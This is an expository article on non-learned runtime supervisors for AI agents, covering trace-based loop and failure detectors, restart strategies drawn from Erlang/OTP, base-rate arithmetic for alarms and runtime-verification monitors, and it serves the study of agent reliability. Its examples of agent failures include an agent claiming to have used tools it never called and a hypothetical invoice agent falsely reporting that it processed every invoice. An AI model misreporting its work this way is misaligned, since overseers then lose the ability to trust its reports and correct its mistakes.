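# Runtime monitoring and restart of AI agents by non-learned supervisors

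## Agents, supervisors and the ways agents fail

A runtime supervisor is a program that monitors another program and decides whether to let it continue, stop it, restart it or hand its job to something else. Engineers built supervisors for telephone exchanges and servers long before AI agents existed, and arranged them in supervision trees, where supervisors monitor workers and other supervisors. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (Ge, Feng and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as a system that relies on a language model as its main decision-maker when it selects and carries out actions toward a goal. Like any software, an agent can crash or freeze. It can also run to completion while doing the wrong job, a failure that the designers of older supervisors had less reason to look for.

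A non-learned supervisor contains no trained model. It may be a counter, a timer, a small state machine or a statistical alarm. Much of its appeal is that it needs little computation. Dubey (2026), in *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, timed a statistical monitor at under a millisecond per step, whereas a language model that judges every step needs an extra model call for each one. How many failures a non-learned supervisor can catch depends on the record the agent leaves.

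### The agent loop and its trace

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The program around the model, called the harness, combines the user's request with standing instructions and a list of tools, such as a shell for running commands, and sends the whole text to the model. The model returns either a final message or a tool call. If it returns a tool call, the harness runs the tool, appends the output to the text and queries the model again. Unless someone has set a limit, this repeats, sometimes for hundreds of tool calls, until the model returns a message with no tool call. That message ends the loop whether or not the job is done.

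Each pass adds records to the trace, the ordered log of messages, tool calls, results, errors and times. In one of Bolin's samples, a record holds a shell command that prints a README file, and the next holds the file's text under the same call identifier. A supervisor has only the trace to work from. It has no access to the model's internal state, and its only information about the outside world is what the tools reported. When the text grows too long for the model, the harness replaces the older part with a summary, but a supervisor can keep the original and so have information the agent has lost.

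Anthropic's *How the agent loop works*, part of the documentation for a kit for building agents on its Claude models, describes where developers can add a supervisor. They can attach hooks, which are small functions that run before a tool runs, after it returns or when the agent finishes. Hooks run in the developer's own program, outside the text that the model reads, and can reject a tool call before it executes. Developers can also cap the number of turns or the money spent, though neither is limited by default. When the loop ends, the kit returns a status of success, limit reached or error during execution. "Success" means that the loop ended normally, even if the agent's answer is wrong.

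A supervisor can also run further from the agent, as a separate process with its own clock. The simplest example is a watchdog timer, which raises an alarm if a set time passes without any sign that the agent is still running.

### Hand-written, fitted and learned monitors

The monitor is the part of a supervisor that reads the trace and raises the alarm. In a hand-written monitor, people set both the rules and the thresholds. For example, OpenHands' *Agent Stuck Detector*, part of an open-source platform for coding agents, raises an alarm when the same action produces the same result four times or ends in an error three times. It also raises one when an agent sends three messages in a row without progress or alternates between two actions for six cycles.

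The three-errors rule can be written as a small finite-state monitor, which is always in one of a fixed number of states and moves between them as events arrive. It needs four states: no failures yet, one, two, and alarm. The same transcript always produces the same verdict. Each identical failed call moves the monitor forward, but designers differ on what moves it back. OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models, sets out its rules in *Doom loop detection*. Using other tools between the identical calls doesn't reset the count, but changing the inputs does. Five identical calls made at once count as one, because the model had not yet received a result to learn from.

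A fitted monitor has a fixed statistical or automaton form, with constants or states that come from past runs. In *Automata from Agent Traces*, Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026) reduce each message in a trace to a label such as "search", "edit" or "execute". They make one state per label, plus a starting state, and count how often each label followed another in past runs. They then score new runs for surprise, with steps that were rare in the past adding more to the score than common ones. On twelve public datasets, the automata had between 7 and 43 states, few enough to draw on a page. *ProbGuard* (2025) uses a related model, a Markov chain, which gives the probabilities of moving from one state to the next. Its monitor intervenes when the estimated probability of staying safe drops below a threshold set by the user.

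A learned monitor is either a neural network trained to recognise failure or a language model used to judge the run. The language model is easy to set up because it needs only a prompt and a copy of the trace.

The boundary of "non-learned" is therefore unclear, and fitted monitors are borderline cases. Cho and colleagues' automaton contains no neural network, but its contents come from data. Dubey's main monitor is harder to classify because it is an echo-state network, a recurrent neural network whose internal connections are random and fixed. Least squares fits only the output layer, using healthy runs, to predict the next step, and large prediction errors accumulate until they trigger an alarm. The network is not trained to recognise failure, so it belongs with the fitted monitors, although a reader who counts every neural network as learned would disagree. *PrefixGuard* (2026) describes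 a learned monitor that is also near the boundary. The monitor is trained on the outcomes of past runs to predict from a partial run whether failure is coming. It represents runs as paths through a readable finite automaton with a risk attached to each state, but the events that drive the automaton are also products of training.

A hand-written rule can be used from the first day, though how well it works depends on how well its author guessed. A fitted monitor first needs data from earlier runs of the same set-up. When Dubey calibrated the echo-state monitor on one open model and moved it unchanged to another, with matched tasks and tools, it ranked failing runs about as well as chance.

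### Eight classes of failure

The classes below differ in what remains of the process and in what a monitor could find in the trace.

| Class | Is the process alive? | What the trace shows |
|---|---|---|
| Crash | No, or alive but unable to continue | An exception or fatal error, then nothing useful |
| Hang | Yes, but idle | No new event while the clock runs on |
| Loop | Yes, and busy | The same action, or a close variant, again and again |
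| Cascade of tool errors | Yes, and busy | One error result after another as the agent tries to work around them |
| Behavioural drift | Yes, and busy | Well-formed steps that depart from the assigned task or from normal conduct |
| Corrupted input | Yes | A tool result that is garbled, off-topic or wrong, followed by ordinary-looking steps |
| Fabrication | Yes | A figure or claim with no tool result behind it |
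| Silent failure | Yes, up to a normal ending | A final message and a normal status, with no error, crash or timeout |

These overlap. Silent failure is an outcome, and drift, corrupted input and fabrication often end in it, as do plain omissions and wrong sums.

*Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) covers 255 bug reports in which the failure depended on a particular response from the model. The reports came from two command-line agents, Codex and Google's Gemini-CLI, and two frameworks for building agents, LangChain and CrewAI. Of the failures, 108 were silent errors, 71 were crashes, 33 were retry loops and 9 were hangs. In the other 34, a raw error message appeared in place of an answer. These shares don't measure how often agents fail in each way. The selection left out network faults and other ordinary breakdowns, which probably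 raises the silent share, while silent failures that nobody noticed produce no reports, which lowers it.

Their cases also show that the state of the process is a poor clue by itself. In one Gemini-CLI report, the program kept running, but every new prompt brought back the same error. Chen and colleagues count this as a crash because the session could not continue. In a Codex report, the harness killed a command that had timed out, but a child process survived and held the output channel open, so the harness waited indefinitely. A hook that fires when a tool returns would not have fired, and only a timer outside the harness would have helped. *Why Does the LLM Stop Computing* (2026), a study of open-source language-model software, makes the same distinction between crashes and hangs. It describes a hung process as one that stops responding without crashing and may leave no error message.

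Loops are easy to recognise when the agent repeats itself word for word, but harder when it varies the wording. One Gemini-CLI agent kept trying to replace text that did not exist in the file, rereading the file between attempts, until it hit the iteration limit or the user gave up. Other failures can also cause loops. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a cascade in which a tool error leads to a reasoning error as the agent tries to recover, and then to an endless loop.

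Drift can begin with a misread instruction. A Codex agent started a helper and passed it a copy of the conversation. The helper mistook its parent's instructions for its own and tried to start more helpers. The clearest case of fabrication is an agent that claimed to have opened a browser's developer tools and observed a network request, when the harness had no record of any such tool call.

Corrupted input can cause failures far downstream of where it enters a system. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) describes an incident in a personal-assistant system that Wu built and runs. A logging mistake stored the text of an HTTP error where notes should have been. The language model that next read the notes wrote a confident analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis". No detector fired, and the system sent the analysis to the user as a routine digest.

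The harness strongly affects which class a fault falls into. When a model supplied malformed arguments to a tool, LangChain mostly crashed (11 of 12 reports), Gemini-CLI often looped (13 of 29), and CrewAI mostly printed the raw error (5 of 7). LangChain tended to pass the exception upward, whereas Gemini-CLI returned the error to the model for another try. A designer therefore cannot tell which monitor will be needed from the model's behavior alone.

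*Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) sorts agent failures into those of control flow, action and reasoning. Control-flow failures, such as loops and premature endings, disrupt the order of events, and failed actions tend to leave an error in a result. Bad reasoning may do neither, in which case a monitor that reads only labels and error flags cannot detect it.

### An agent that adds up invoices

Suppose an agent has to read 40 supplier invoices, add up the amounts and record the total in the accounts. The correct total is 48,210 euros. A healthy trace contains 40 reads, a sum, one write and a closing message.

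An agent can get stuck in a loop. For example, if invoice 17 is locked, the agent's attempt to read it returns an error, and the agent sends the same read again. A three-errors rule stops it at the third attempt. If the agent instead tries a slightly different file path each time, a count of identical calls never rises, and the run continues until it reaches a limit on turns or money.

*Corrupted input.* The scan of invoice 23 gives 9,100 euros, but the paper invoice is for 910. The agent adds correctly and records a total of 56,400 euros, so each step follows from the one before it. Dubey concludes that no monitor can find a wrong but well-formed number from the trace alone and that it needs an outside reference, such as the purchase order.

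*Fabrication.* A tool returns nothing for invoice 31, and the agent enters 1,180 euros, close to the average of the other invoices. A deterministic check can catch this. It is a hand-written test that recomputes or cross-references something the agent claimed or had to do. Here it would search the tool results for 1,180 and not find it.

In a *silent failure by omission*, the agent stops after 37 invoices, records their sum and reports that it has processed every invoice. The loop ends with the status "success". A supervisor can detect the omission by counting how many invoices the agent read.

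Dubey built similar checks. One recomputes a stated total from the run's tool results, and another confirms that the agent made every required call. These checks work because someone knew in advance that the task had a total and a fixed set of parts. Equivalent checks would be harder to write for a task like "improve this codebase".

### Retry, restart, rollback and fallback

The possible responses to an alarm differ in how much of the failed run they keep. A retry repeats the failed step within the same run, so everything the agent has read stays in its context, including the errors. This can be a handicap because, as Chen and colleagues note, a loop pollutes the context and affects later work. A restart ends the run and begins again from a clean initial state, so if the trouble came at invoice 17, the sixteen good reads before it are lost. A rollback returns the run to a saved earlier point,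 called a checkpoint, and continues from there. Anthropic's kit supports something close to rollback, since a developer can resume a session with its full context or fork it into a separate branch.

None of these necessarily undoes what the agent has already done outside its own conversation. If the invoice agent wrote a wrong total before the alarm, a restarted run may write another beside it.

A fallback hands control to a simpler, trusted component. For the invoices, it might be a script that adds the amounts it can read and lists the rest for a clerk. The handover has to be visible. In one of Wu's incidents, when the model call in a weekly review job failed, a mechanical filter took over and output leftover headings as the review, while the status file recorded that a language model had written it. The result looked plausible enough to pass casual inspection for weeks.

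The right response depends on the fault. A transient fault is one that a fresh attempt is likely to avoid, such as a file that a colleague has open for a minute. A deterministic fault recurs under the same conditions, such as a damaged file. The distinction is slightly less sharp for language models, because the same prompt can produce different output on a second attempt, so a reasoning error may disappear even though nothing in the environment has changed. In Dubey's experiments, retrying against a broken tool layer produced the same broken result, and the supervisor helped by ending the run early. A supervisor that can't resolve a fault itself can escalate, which means passing the case to a stronger monitor or to a person.

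### Detection, false alarms and the base rate

The detection rate is the share of failing runs that a monitor flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of healthy runs that it flags. Most monitors produce a score and flag a run when the score exceeds a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more failures but also flags more healthy runs.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen failing run scores above a randomly chosen healthy one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It doesn't depend on any one alarm threshold, so a monitor with a respectable AUROC can still be useless at the threshold chosen for its alarm. On AFTraj-2K, a public collection of agent runs, Dubey's echo-state monitor reached an AUROC of 0.745, but at the threshold meant to allow 5% false alarms it detected only 4.8% of the failures, about the same as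 flagging 5% of runs at random.

An operator who receives an alarm wants to know something else, namely how likely it is to be right. This is precision, the share of alarms that point to a real failure. With *p* for the share of runs that fail, *d* for the detection rate and *f* for the false-alarm rate,

$$\text{precision} = \frac{p\,d}{p\,d + (1-p)\,f}.$$

If 50 of 1,000 runs fail, a monitor that detects 60% of failures and flags 5% of healthy runs will catch 30 failures, miss 20, and raise about 48 false alarms. Fewer than four in ten of its roughly 78 alarms are therefore correct. That may be acceptable if an alarm triggers a quick extra check, but if it triggers a restart, the supervisor discards about 48 healthy runs to interrupt 30 failing ones.

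A much larger share of the same monitor's alarms are correct when the agent fails more often. If 300 of the 1,000 runs fail, the monitor catches 180 of them and flags 35 healthy runs, so five in six alarms are correct. Test sets often contain far more failures than an operator would tolerate in service, so precision measured on them is higher than the operator would see. In one of Dubey's comparisons, roughly half the runs failed. The statistical monitor caught 54% of the failures and flagged 11 of 63 healthy runs, so about three in four alarms were correct. If only 5% of runs failed, the same two rates would make one in seven alarms correct.

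Dubey's deterministic checks flagged none of those 63 healthy runs and none of 64 in a later batch. That is a good record, but 127 runs is a small sample, and at 95% confidence the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 2.3%, or about 22 false alarms in 950 healthy runs.

It also matters whether a false-alarm rate applies to each step or to a whole run. A monitor that wrongly flags 1% of healthy steps would interrupt about a third of healthy runs over the forty reads of the invoice task, if its errors are independent. Dubey avoids this by setting the threshold from the highest score that each healthy run reaches at any step, so the 5% limit on false alarms applies to whole runs.

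## Process supervision in conventional software

Supervisors in conventional software can usually detect failures more easily than monitors for AI agents, because the runtime notifies them when a process dies. A monitor for an agent has to infer from the trace whether a run is failing. The best-known supervisor design comes from Erlang, a language Ericsson engineers developed for telephone exchanges, and its OTP libraries. Some developers have built agent runtimes directly on OTP.

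### How an Erlang/OTP supervisor works

An Erlang program consists of many small processes that share no memory and exchange messages. Two processes can be linked, so that when one ends, the runtime sends the other an exit signal with the reason. By default, an abnormal exit signal ends the receiving process too. A supervisor links itself to each process it starts, called a child, and overrides this default for itself so that it receives exit signals as messages it can act on.

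Erlang/OTP's *Supervisor Behaviour* describes a supervisor that starts its children in a listed order and, by default, restarts any child that ends, whatever the reason. A developer can instead choose never to restart a child, or to restart it only after an abnormal end. An agent with a single task needs the "abnormal end" setting, because under the default the supervisor would start it again after every success.

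The restart strategy determines what happens to the other children. Suppose the invoice system starts a database connection, then a file reader that uses the connection, then the agent, which uses the reader. If the file reader crashes, the three main strategies have these effects:

- One-for-one restarts the file reader and leaves the rest alone.
- Rest-for-one stops the agent, because it started after the reader, and then restarts the reader and the agent.
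- One-for-all stops the agent and the connection too, and then restarts all three.

Rest-for-one fits this system best because the agent may still be waiting for an answer from a reader that no longer exists. To stop a child, the supervisor sends a shutdown signal and waits for the child to exit. The default wait for an ordinary worker is five seconds. If the child is still running after that, the supervisor sends a kill signal, which the child can't intercept.

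Some children crash again as soon as they restart, so every supervisor has a restart-intensity limit, which defaults to one restart in five seconds. If restarts exceed the limit, the supervisor stops all its children and then itself. The supervisor one level up then either restarts that whole branch or stops in the same way. Each escalation resets more of the system, which may clear a fault that a smaller restart left in place. But restarts multiply across levels, so if two levels each allow 10, a child that always crashes will restart about 100 times before the application stops.

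An OTP supervisor restarts a child process after receiving its exit signal. A child that hangs or loops doesn't send one, so the supervisor leaves it running unless something else ends it.

### Watchdogs, heartbeats and failure detectors

Engineers use timers to detect hangs. *Why Do Computers Stop and What Can Be Done About It?* (Gray, 1985) describes two ways to do this in Tandem's fault-tolerant computers. A module can regularly send an "I AM ALIVE" message, now called a heartbeat, or it can keep resetting a watchdog timer before the timer runs out. Kubernetes, which runs software across many machines, regularly sends each program queries called probes. It restarts a program that fails its liveness probe and stops sending work to one that fails its readiness probe.

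A heartbeat shows only that the code sending it is still running. A separate thread may keep sending heartbeats after the agent's main loop has hung. If the harness sends a heartbeat after each tool call, the heartbeats stop when the agent hangs but continue when it is stuck in a loop, because it keeps making tool calls. To catch a loop, the supervisor must reset its timer only when the agent makes progress, such as by finishing another invoice.

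In distributed-systems theory, heartbeats and probes are failure detectors. In a 1996 paper, Tushar Chandra and Sam Toueg classified these detectors by two properties. A detector is complete if it eventually suspects every process that crashes, and accurate if it doesn't suspect processes that are still running. A detector can trivially be complete by suspecting every process, or accurate by suspecting none. Achieving both is hard when messages can take arbitrarily long, because a slow process looks the same as a crashed one until it answers. A common compromise is to lengthen the timeout after every false suspicion. If delays have some upper bound, even an unknown one, the detector eventually stops making mistakes.

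Completeness and accuracy resemble the detection rate and the false-alarm rate, but they apply only to crashes, and completeness does not require detection within a fixed time. A perfect failure detector would raise no alarm about the agent that stopped after 37 invoices and reported success, because the agent did not crash.

Steinder and Franke (2026) make this mismatch part of a wider argument in *Towards an Agent Operating System*. Classical failure detectors assume that a process fails by crashing and that an outside observer can tell whether it is healthy or not. But an agent can return a wrong answer with an HTTP success code, and a liveness probe can't detect the error. The agent's report on its own work may also be false. A watchdog timer is hard to set because nobody knows in advance how many model calls a task will need. Steinder and Franke argue from the design of these systems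 and offer no measurements, but the many silent errors in Chen and colleagues' bug reports are consistent with their view.

### Evidence that restarting works

Gray examined failure reports from more than 2,000 Tandem systems over seven months. Of the 166 reported failures, he excluded those from new products with recurring problems and those of unduplicated discs, which left 107. Administration, which includes maintenance and operator error, accounted for 42% of these and software for 25%. Gray estimated that the reports covered about half of all failures. Software still stopped a system only about once in 50 years of operation, even though he guessed that Tandem's four million lines of code contained several thousand bugs.

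Jim Gray argued that most bugs left in mature software are transient. He called them Heisenbugs, because they tend to vanish when someone looks for them, and he called the deterministic ones Bohrbugs. A Heisenbug might occur only when two events happen in an unusual order, or when a counter overflows at a bad moment. If the program restarts and tries again, those conditions have usually changed.

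Gray tested this on error logs from several dozen systems, using the logs of the spooler, a program that queues jobs for printing. When a spooler process detected a fault, it stopped, and a partner process retried the operation. Only one of 132 software faults recurred on the retry. This result comes from a single program, and Gray presented the general claim as a conjecture. He also cited a less favourable figure for IBM's MVS/XA operating system, whose recovery routines kept the system running in 76% of the cases they handled.

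Tandem's design made these retries possible. Its "fail-fast" processes checked their inputs, intermediate results and outputs, and stopped at the first error. The simplest kind of backup process then took over with no record of what the failed one had been doing. Transactions made this safe by grouping changes so that either all of them took effect or none did. The system could undo any unfinished transaction before the backup tried again.

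In *Microreboot* (2004), Candea, Kawamoto and colleagues tested whether restarting a small part of a program could replace restarting all of it. They modified a Java auction site modelled on eBay so that its components kept all important data in outside stores, such as a database. A recovery manager first restarted the component that seemed to be at fault. If the failures continued, it restarted larger and larger parts, up to the operating system, and finally notified a person.

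Candea and colleagues injected 26 kinds of fault, including deadlocks, infinite loops, memory leaks and corrupted data. Nineteen needed at most a restart of one or more components, and two of those needed no restart. In a test with three injected faults and 500 simulated users, 11,752 requests failed when the manager restarted the whole Java process each time, compared with 233 when it restarted only components, a drop of 98%. Most components restarted in 411 to 601 milliseconds while the rest of the site kept working. Restarting the whole process took 19 seconds.

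Because restarting a component disrupts so little, an operator can also accept more false alarms. A full restart caused as many failed requests as about fifty component restarts, so the recovery manager could act on weak evidence. The healthy runs lost to false alarms in the earlier base-rate example would matter far less if each restart took half a second.

Wrong but valid data was harder to handle. Candea and colleagues replaced some values with nulls, some with impossible values and some with plausible but wrong ones, for example by swapping two users' identifiers. For four of the five kinds of plausible wrong value, the site resumed service after a restart, but someone still had to repair the database by hand. To detect errors such as a changed bid amount, they had to send every request to a second, healthy copy of the site and compare the answers. An operator wouldn't normally have a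 copy known to be correct.

### Faults that return after a restart

Bug reports from open-source software suggest that transient faults can be much rarer than Gray believed. Of 139 serious bugs that users reported in the late 1990s in the Apache web server, the GNOME desktop and the MySQL database, 113 (81%) were deterministic, meaning that the same requests would trigger them every time. One release of Apache, for example, crashed whenever a browser sent a very long web address. Another 14 bugs (10%) depended on a condition that would probably still be present on a retry, such as a full disk. Only 12 (9%), including several races between threads, were likely to disappear on a retry.

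Part of the gap arises because Gray's log recorded faults as they occurred on machines in use, whereas the open-source figures count each distinct bug once, however often it caused a failure. Users may also be less likely to report a crash they can't reproduce, which would keep transient faults out of the bug reports.

The software also differed in maturity. Gray limited his conjecture to programs that had been extensively tested and run in production for months or years, by which time most deterministic bugs are gone. The open-source projects were adding features quickly, and new code introduces more deterministic bugs.

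Finally, the figures are based on different kinds of recovery. The open-source figures are based on an assumed general-purpose mechanism that restores all of the program's state, including any leaked memory or file handles, before it tries again. Tandem's backups often started from a different state. Process pairs recovered from 82% of the software faults that Lee and Iyer examined in Tandem's operating system in 1993. Some of those recoveries happened because the backup had different contents in memory or never repeated the failed request, and some of the faults had affected only the backup. Without those cases, only 29% of the faults were transient.

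Candea and colleagues chose the faults for their microreboot experiments on the advice of engineers who ran similar systems, and included no bug that a particular request triggers every time. The experiments show that a restart clears stuck threads and corrupted memory with little disruption. Because the faults were chosen by hand, the experiments don't show how many real failures are transient faults of this kind.

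### Testing "let it crash" on an agent

Erlang programmers call their approach "let it crash". They let a failing process die and have its supervisor start a new one, instead of writing code to handle every possible error. This works well if failures are visible, the process's state can be discarded, the fault is transient and restarting takes little time and compute, but agents only partly meet these conditions.

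A fail-fast process stops when something is wrong, but an agent usually carries on. In a case like the misread invoice 23, the supervisor receives no error to act on. Deterministic checks make an agent behave more like a fail-fast process, because a failed check can end the run as soon as the figures stop agreeing.

*Disposable state.* The auction site could discard a component's memory because everything important was stored elsewhere. Much of an agent's work exists only in its context until the agent writes it to storage. Developers can keep this work outside the context, for instance by saving each invoice amount to a file as soon as the agent reads it.

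The opposite problem is state that a restart can't remove. A database can undo an unfinished transaction, but a supervisor can't take back an email or a payment. Steinder and Franke note that existing operating systems have no way to mark an action as reversible, open to later compensation, or irreversible. Candea and colleagues allowed automatic retries only for idempotent requests, which have the same effect whether they are carried out once or twice. The invoice agent's final write could be idempotent if each batch had a number and a second total for the same batch replaced the first.

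Unlike a web server such as Apache, which has to handle the request it receives, an agent chooses its own tool calls and may choose differently after a restart. A bug that stops one tool every time can therefore act as a transient fault for the agent. For example, a new run might open the same invoice with a different tool and avoid the bug. Experiments with agents are needed to measure how often this happens, because the older studies held the requests fixed.

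*Cheap restart.* Candea and colleagues designed for services that handle many short requests, so a restart loses only a small fraction of the day's work. An agent may lose hours. Suppose each invoice read has an independent 5% chance of a transient failure that ends the run. If every failure sends the agent back to the first invoice, the expected number of reads before it completes all 40 is

$$\frac{0.95^{-40}-1}{0.05} \approx 136.$$

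With a checkpoint after every invoice, the expected number is only about 42.

However, checkpoints can contain corrupted data. *The Impact of Recovery Mechanisms on the Likelihood of Saving Corrupted State* (Chandra and Chen, 2002) measured how often recovery systems save data that a fault has already damaged. Checkpointing and logging worked well for faults in the operating system but badly for faults in the application, because they often saved the corrupted state. In the invoice task, every checkpoint after number 23 would contain the wrong 9,100 euros. A rollback helps only if it returns to a point before the error, and the supervisor may not know where the error began.

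### A restart limit that never trips

Suppose a supervisor allows 3 restarts in 60 seconds, and the invoice agent loops at the locked invoice 17. Its calls vary enough that the three-errors rule doesn't stop it, so it runs until a timer ends the run after 20 minutes. The supervisor restarts the agent, which reaches the same file and loops again. Because the restarts are 20 minutes apart, the supervisor never reaches its limit and never escalates. While the file stays locked, the supervisor restarts the agent 72 times a day, the model runs continuously, and no total reaches the accounts.

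In general, if a supervisor allows *R* restarts in *P* seconds and the restarts are *T* seconds apart, it takes *R* + 1 restarts to break the limit, and these span *RT* seconds. The limit can therefore trip only if

$$T \le \frac{P}{R}.$$

Here *P*/*R* is 20 seconds. The rule catches a process that dies soon after it starts, as conventional programs often do when they can't recover, but misses one that takes longer to go wrong.

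Erlang/OTP's documentation warns of the same gap with faster crashes. With a limit of 10 restarts in one second, a process can keep crashing up to ten times a second until someone intervenes. The documentation suggests a longer period, but to catch the looping agent with three restarts, the period would have to be at least an hour. It advises against periods that long where a supervisor must tolerate bursts of crashes, because the supervisor would then treat unrelated crashes almost an hour apart as a single incident.

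A better solution is to count attempts at each task. After three failed attempts at the same batch of invoices, the supervisor passes the batch to a clerk, however long the attempts took. If the agent works from checkpoints, the count should reset only when another invoice is complete. Candea and colleagues' recovery manager similarly notified a person whenever it detected a recurring pattern of failures.

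A process other than the OTP supervisor can keep the count. Hebert (2015), in *Why have a supervisor behaviour?*, advised a programmer whose system ran unreliable virtual machines to ask whether the rest of the system could run without them. If it can, their failure is a common event, and the developer should handle it in ordinary code. The supervisor then keeps a manager process available, so that users can always start a task and find out whether it failed. An agent is similar to those virtual machines, so a manager process could accept the batch, start the agent, count the attempts and report failure, while an OTP supervisor watches the manager. A limit of 3 restarts in 60 seconds would suit the manager, because it is a small conventional program and would probably crash soon after starting if it were broken.

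### Race conditions in the supervisor

Supervisors can also fail because of bugs in their own restart code. An OTP supervisor avoids many of these bugs by handling one event at a time, so it finishes restarting or stopping a child before it handles the next event. An operator's command to stop a child therefore can't take effect while the supervisor is partway through handling a crash.

Many newer frameworks drop this waiting so that the supervisor can respond at any time. In *Supervision Without Blocking*, Uwejan and Dogdu (2026) studied the consequences in four Rust frameworks, including their own. They catalogued 24 classes of defect and traced eight to the loss of the one-at-a-time rule.

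One defect occurs when a child crashes and an operator orders the supervisor to stop it before the supervisor has read the queued crash notice. The supervisor's records still show the child as running, so it records the crash as a deliberate stop and doesn't count it towards the restart limit. In Uwejan and Dogdu's framework, a child that kept crashing could exceed its restart limit this way. In one configuration, the supervisor permanently deleted the instructions it needed to restart the child. Another defect arose because successive copies of a child had the same identity, so a late death notice from an old copy could cause its healthy replacement to be marked as dead.

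Uwejan and Dogdu's redesign numbers every copy of a child and keeps its status in a single state machine. The supervisor holds each child's final result directly instead of relying on a message that might be lost. The redesign passes 241 tests. For two of the 24 bug classes, they also removed the fix and confirmed that the test then failed, which is stronger evidence than a pass alone. Because they audited mainly their own code, the catalogue is more useful as a list of things to check than as an estimate of how common these bugs are.

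In a cooperative multitasking framework, tasks share a process and each runs until it voluntarily gives up control, so a task that never does can't be stopped from inside the process. Python's asyncio and JavaScript's event loop work similarly, and an agent harness stuck in a tight loop could block a supervisor that shares its process. A supervisor in a separate process can have the operating system kill the harness, but the harness's cleanup code then doesn't run, which may leave the next run with a lock file or a half-written entry in the accounts.

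## What can be proved about monitors and fallbacks

Uwejan and Dogdu's 241 tests show that their supervisor handles the situations they tested. A proof covers every possible run if its premises are true, but premises that suit an operating system or an aircraft may not suit an agent. One group of proofs establishes which rules a finite-state monitor can decide. A short argument about information establishes limits on every monitor, including learned ones. The Simplex architecture, a design from control engineering, guarantees safety if the fallback takes over early enough.

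### A monitor for "no deletion without earlier approval"

Suppose the invoice agent may delete duplicate scans only after a clerk has approved the clean-up. A finite-state monitor for this rule needs three states. It starts in "waiting". An approval moves it to "approved", and a deletion before any approval moves it to "violated". Once it reaches either of these states, it stays there. Other events, such as reads, don't change its state.

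The two runs below contain the same events in a different order.

| Step | Run A | Verdict | Run B | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agent reads invoice 1 | Inconclusive | Agent reads invoice 1 | Inconclusive |
| 2 | Clerk approves | True | Agent deletes a scan | False |
| 3 | Agent deletes a scan | True | Clerk approves | False |

These three verdicts come from *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL* (Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart, 2011). The verdict is "true" if every possible continuation of the trace satisfies the rule, "false" if no continuation does, and "inconclusive" otherwise. In run B, the late approval makes no difference, because nothing after step 2 can repair the early deletion. In the paper's own example, a C++ program must not start a thread before it has finished initialising, and the monitor for that rule has the same three states.

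Bauer and colleagues also show how to build such a monitor for any rule in linear temporal logic (LTL), which adds terms such as "always", "eventually" and "until" to ordinary logic. The method starts with one automaton that accepts runs satisfying the rule and another that accepts runs violating it. After each event, the monitor checks whether each automaton could still accept some continuation. The verdict is true if no violating continuation remains and false if no satisfying one remains. They prove that the monitor gives its verdict at the earliest event that settles the question. In the worst case, the number of states grows doubly exponentially with the length of the rule. But for a collection of rules that engineers commonly use, almost every monitor had fewer than 100 states and transitions combined.

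### Preventing a violation

The monitor in the table gives a verdict on a deletion, but a verdict alone does not prevent it. Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) analyses monitors that follow a program step by step and terminate it when it is about to break a rule. His "security automaton" receives each step before the program takes it. If the automaton has a transition for that step, the program proceeds; otherwise, the monitor terminates it. A hook that runs before each of an agent's tool calls can work this way. A program that reads the log afterwards can only report that the scan was deleted.

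Schneider proved that monitors of this kind can enforce only safety properties. A safety property requires that some bad thing never happens, and every violation becomes definite after a finite number of steps. The monitor can't observe future steps, so if it let a program break a rule because a later step might repair the violation, the program might stop before taking that step. The monitor therefore has to reject the run as soon as the rule is broken, which makes sense only for rules whose violations can't be repaired later.

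The monitor also follows only one run, so it can't enforce a rule that compares runs. For example, it can't enforce a rule that the invoice total must not depend on the order in which the agent reads the invoices, because a single trace contains only one order and one total. To test the rule, a supervisor would have to run the task again in a different order.

Safety properties are easy to combine. Monitors running side by side enforce all their rules, so an operator can add a rule without redesigning the others. Enforcing a stricter rule also enforces a weaker one, but it stops runs that the weaker rule would allow. For example, a ban on all deletions would enforce the approval rule, but it would also prevent the agent from ever removing a duplicate.

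A program can satisfy any rule of this kind by doing nothing. In Schneider's example, a seller has taken a customer's payment. An automaton can stop the seller from doing anything except deliver the service, but it can't make the seller deliver it, so the seller may just stop. An invoice agent that stops after 37 invoices has likewise broken no rule about forbidden actions. A supervisor that can insert missing actions or suppress unwanted ones, instead of only ending the run, can enforce some rules beyond the safety properties. To insert an action, it has to know which one is missing and be able to carry it out.

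### Deadlines and the end of a run

Some rules never receive a verdict. Consider "every request is eventually answered", which in LTL is

$$\mathbf{G}(\text{request} \rightarrow \mathbf{F}\,\text{answer}),$$

where **G** means "always" and **F** means "eventually". However long a request has waited, an answer may still come. And even if the agent has answered every request so far, it may ignore the next one. The verdict is therefore inconclusive after every possible trace.

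Bauer and colleagues call a rule monitorable after a given trace if some continuation could still produce a verdict of true or false. The request rule fails this test from the start, and *From LTL to rLTL Monitoring* (2020) notes that a wide range of formulas fail it too. Some monitorable rules are not safety properties, because a monitor can also confirm that something required has happened.

A deadline turns the request rule into a safety property. To enforce the rule "every request is answered within ten steps", a monitor only has to count the steps since the oldest unanswered request. Schneider points out that a monitor can enforce a limit in execution steps by halting the program before it takes one step too many, but can't enforce a limit in seconds, because time passes whether or not the program is running. A watchdog timer for an agent can therefore only detect that its time limit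 has passed. A step limit can't replace the timer, because an agent that hangs takes no more steps and never reaches the limit.

LTL describes runs that go on forever, but an agent's run normally ends, which makes the request rule easier to handle. In *Progression- vs Automata-based Anticipatory Monitoring of LTL over Finite Traces (Extended Version)*, Winkler, Klassen and colleagues (2026) use a version of LTL for finite traces and list agentic systems among its applications. Their monitor gives one of four verdicts on a rule: permanently satisfied, permanently violated, currently satisfied or currently violated. The request rule is currently violated while a request is open and currently satisfied again once it is answered. They note that every rule in this logic is monitorable.

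When the agent finishes, the current verdict becomes final. For the rule "the agent reads every invoice on the list", the verdict stays "currently violated" until the agent has read all forty. A supervisor that checks the verdict when the agent tries to finish would catch the agent that stopped after 37. As with the earlier deterministic checks, someone has to supply the list in advance.

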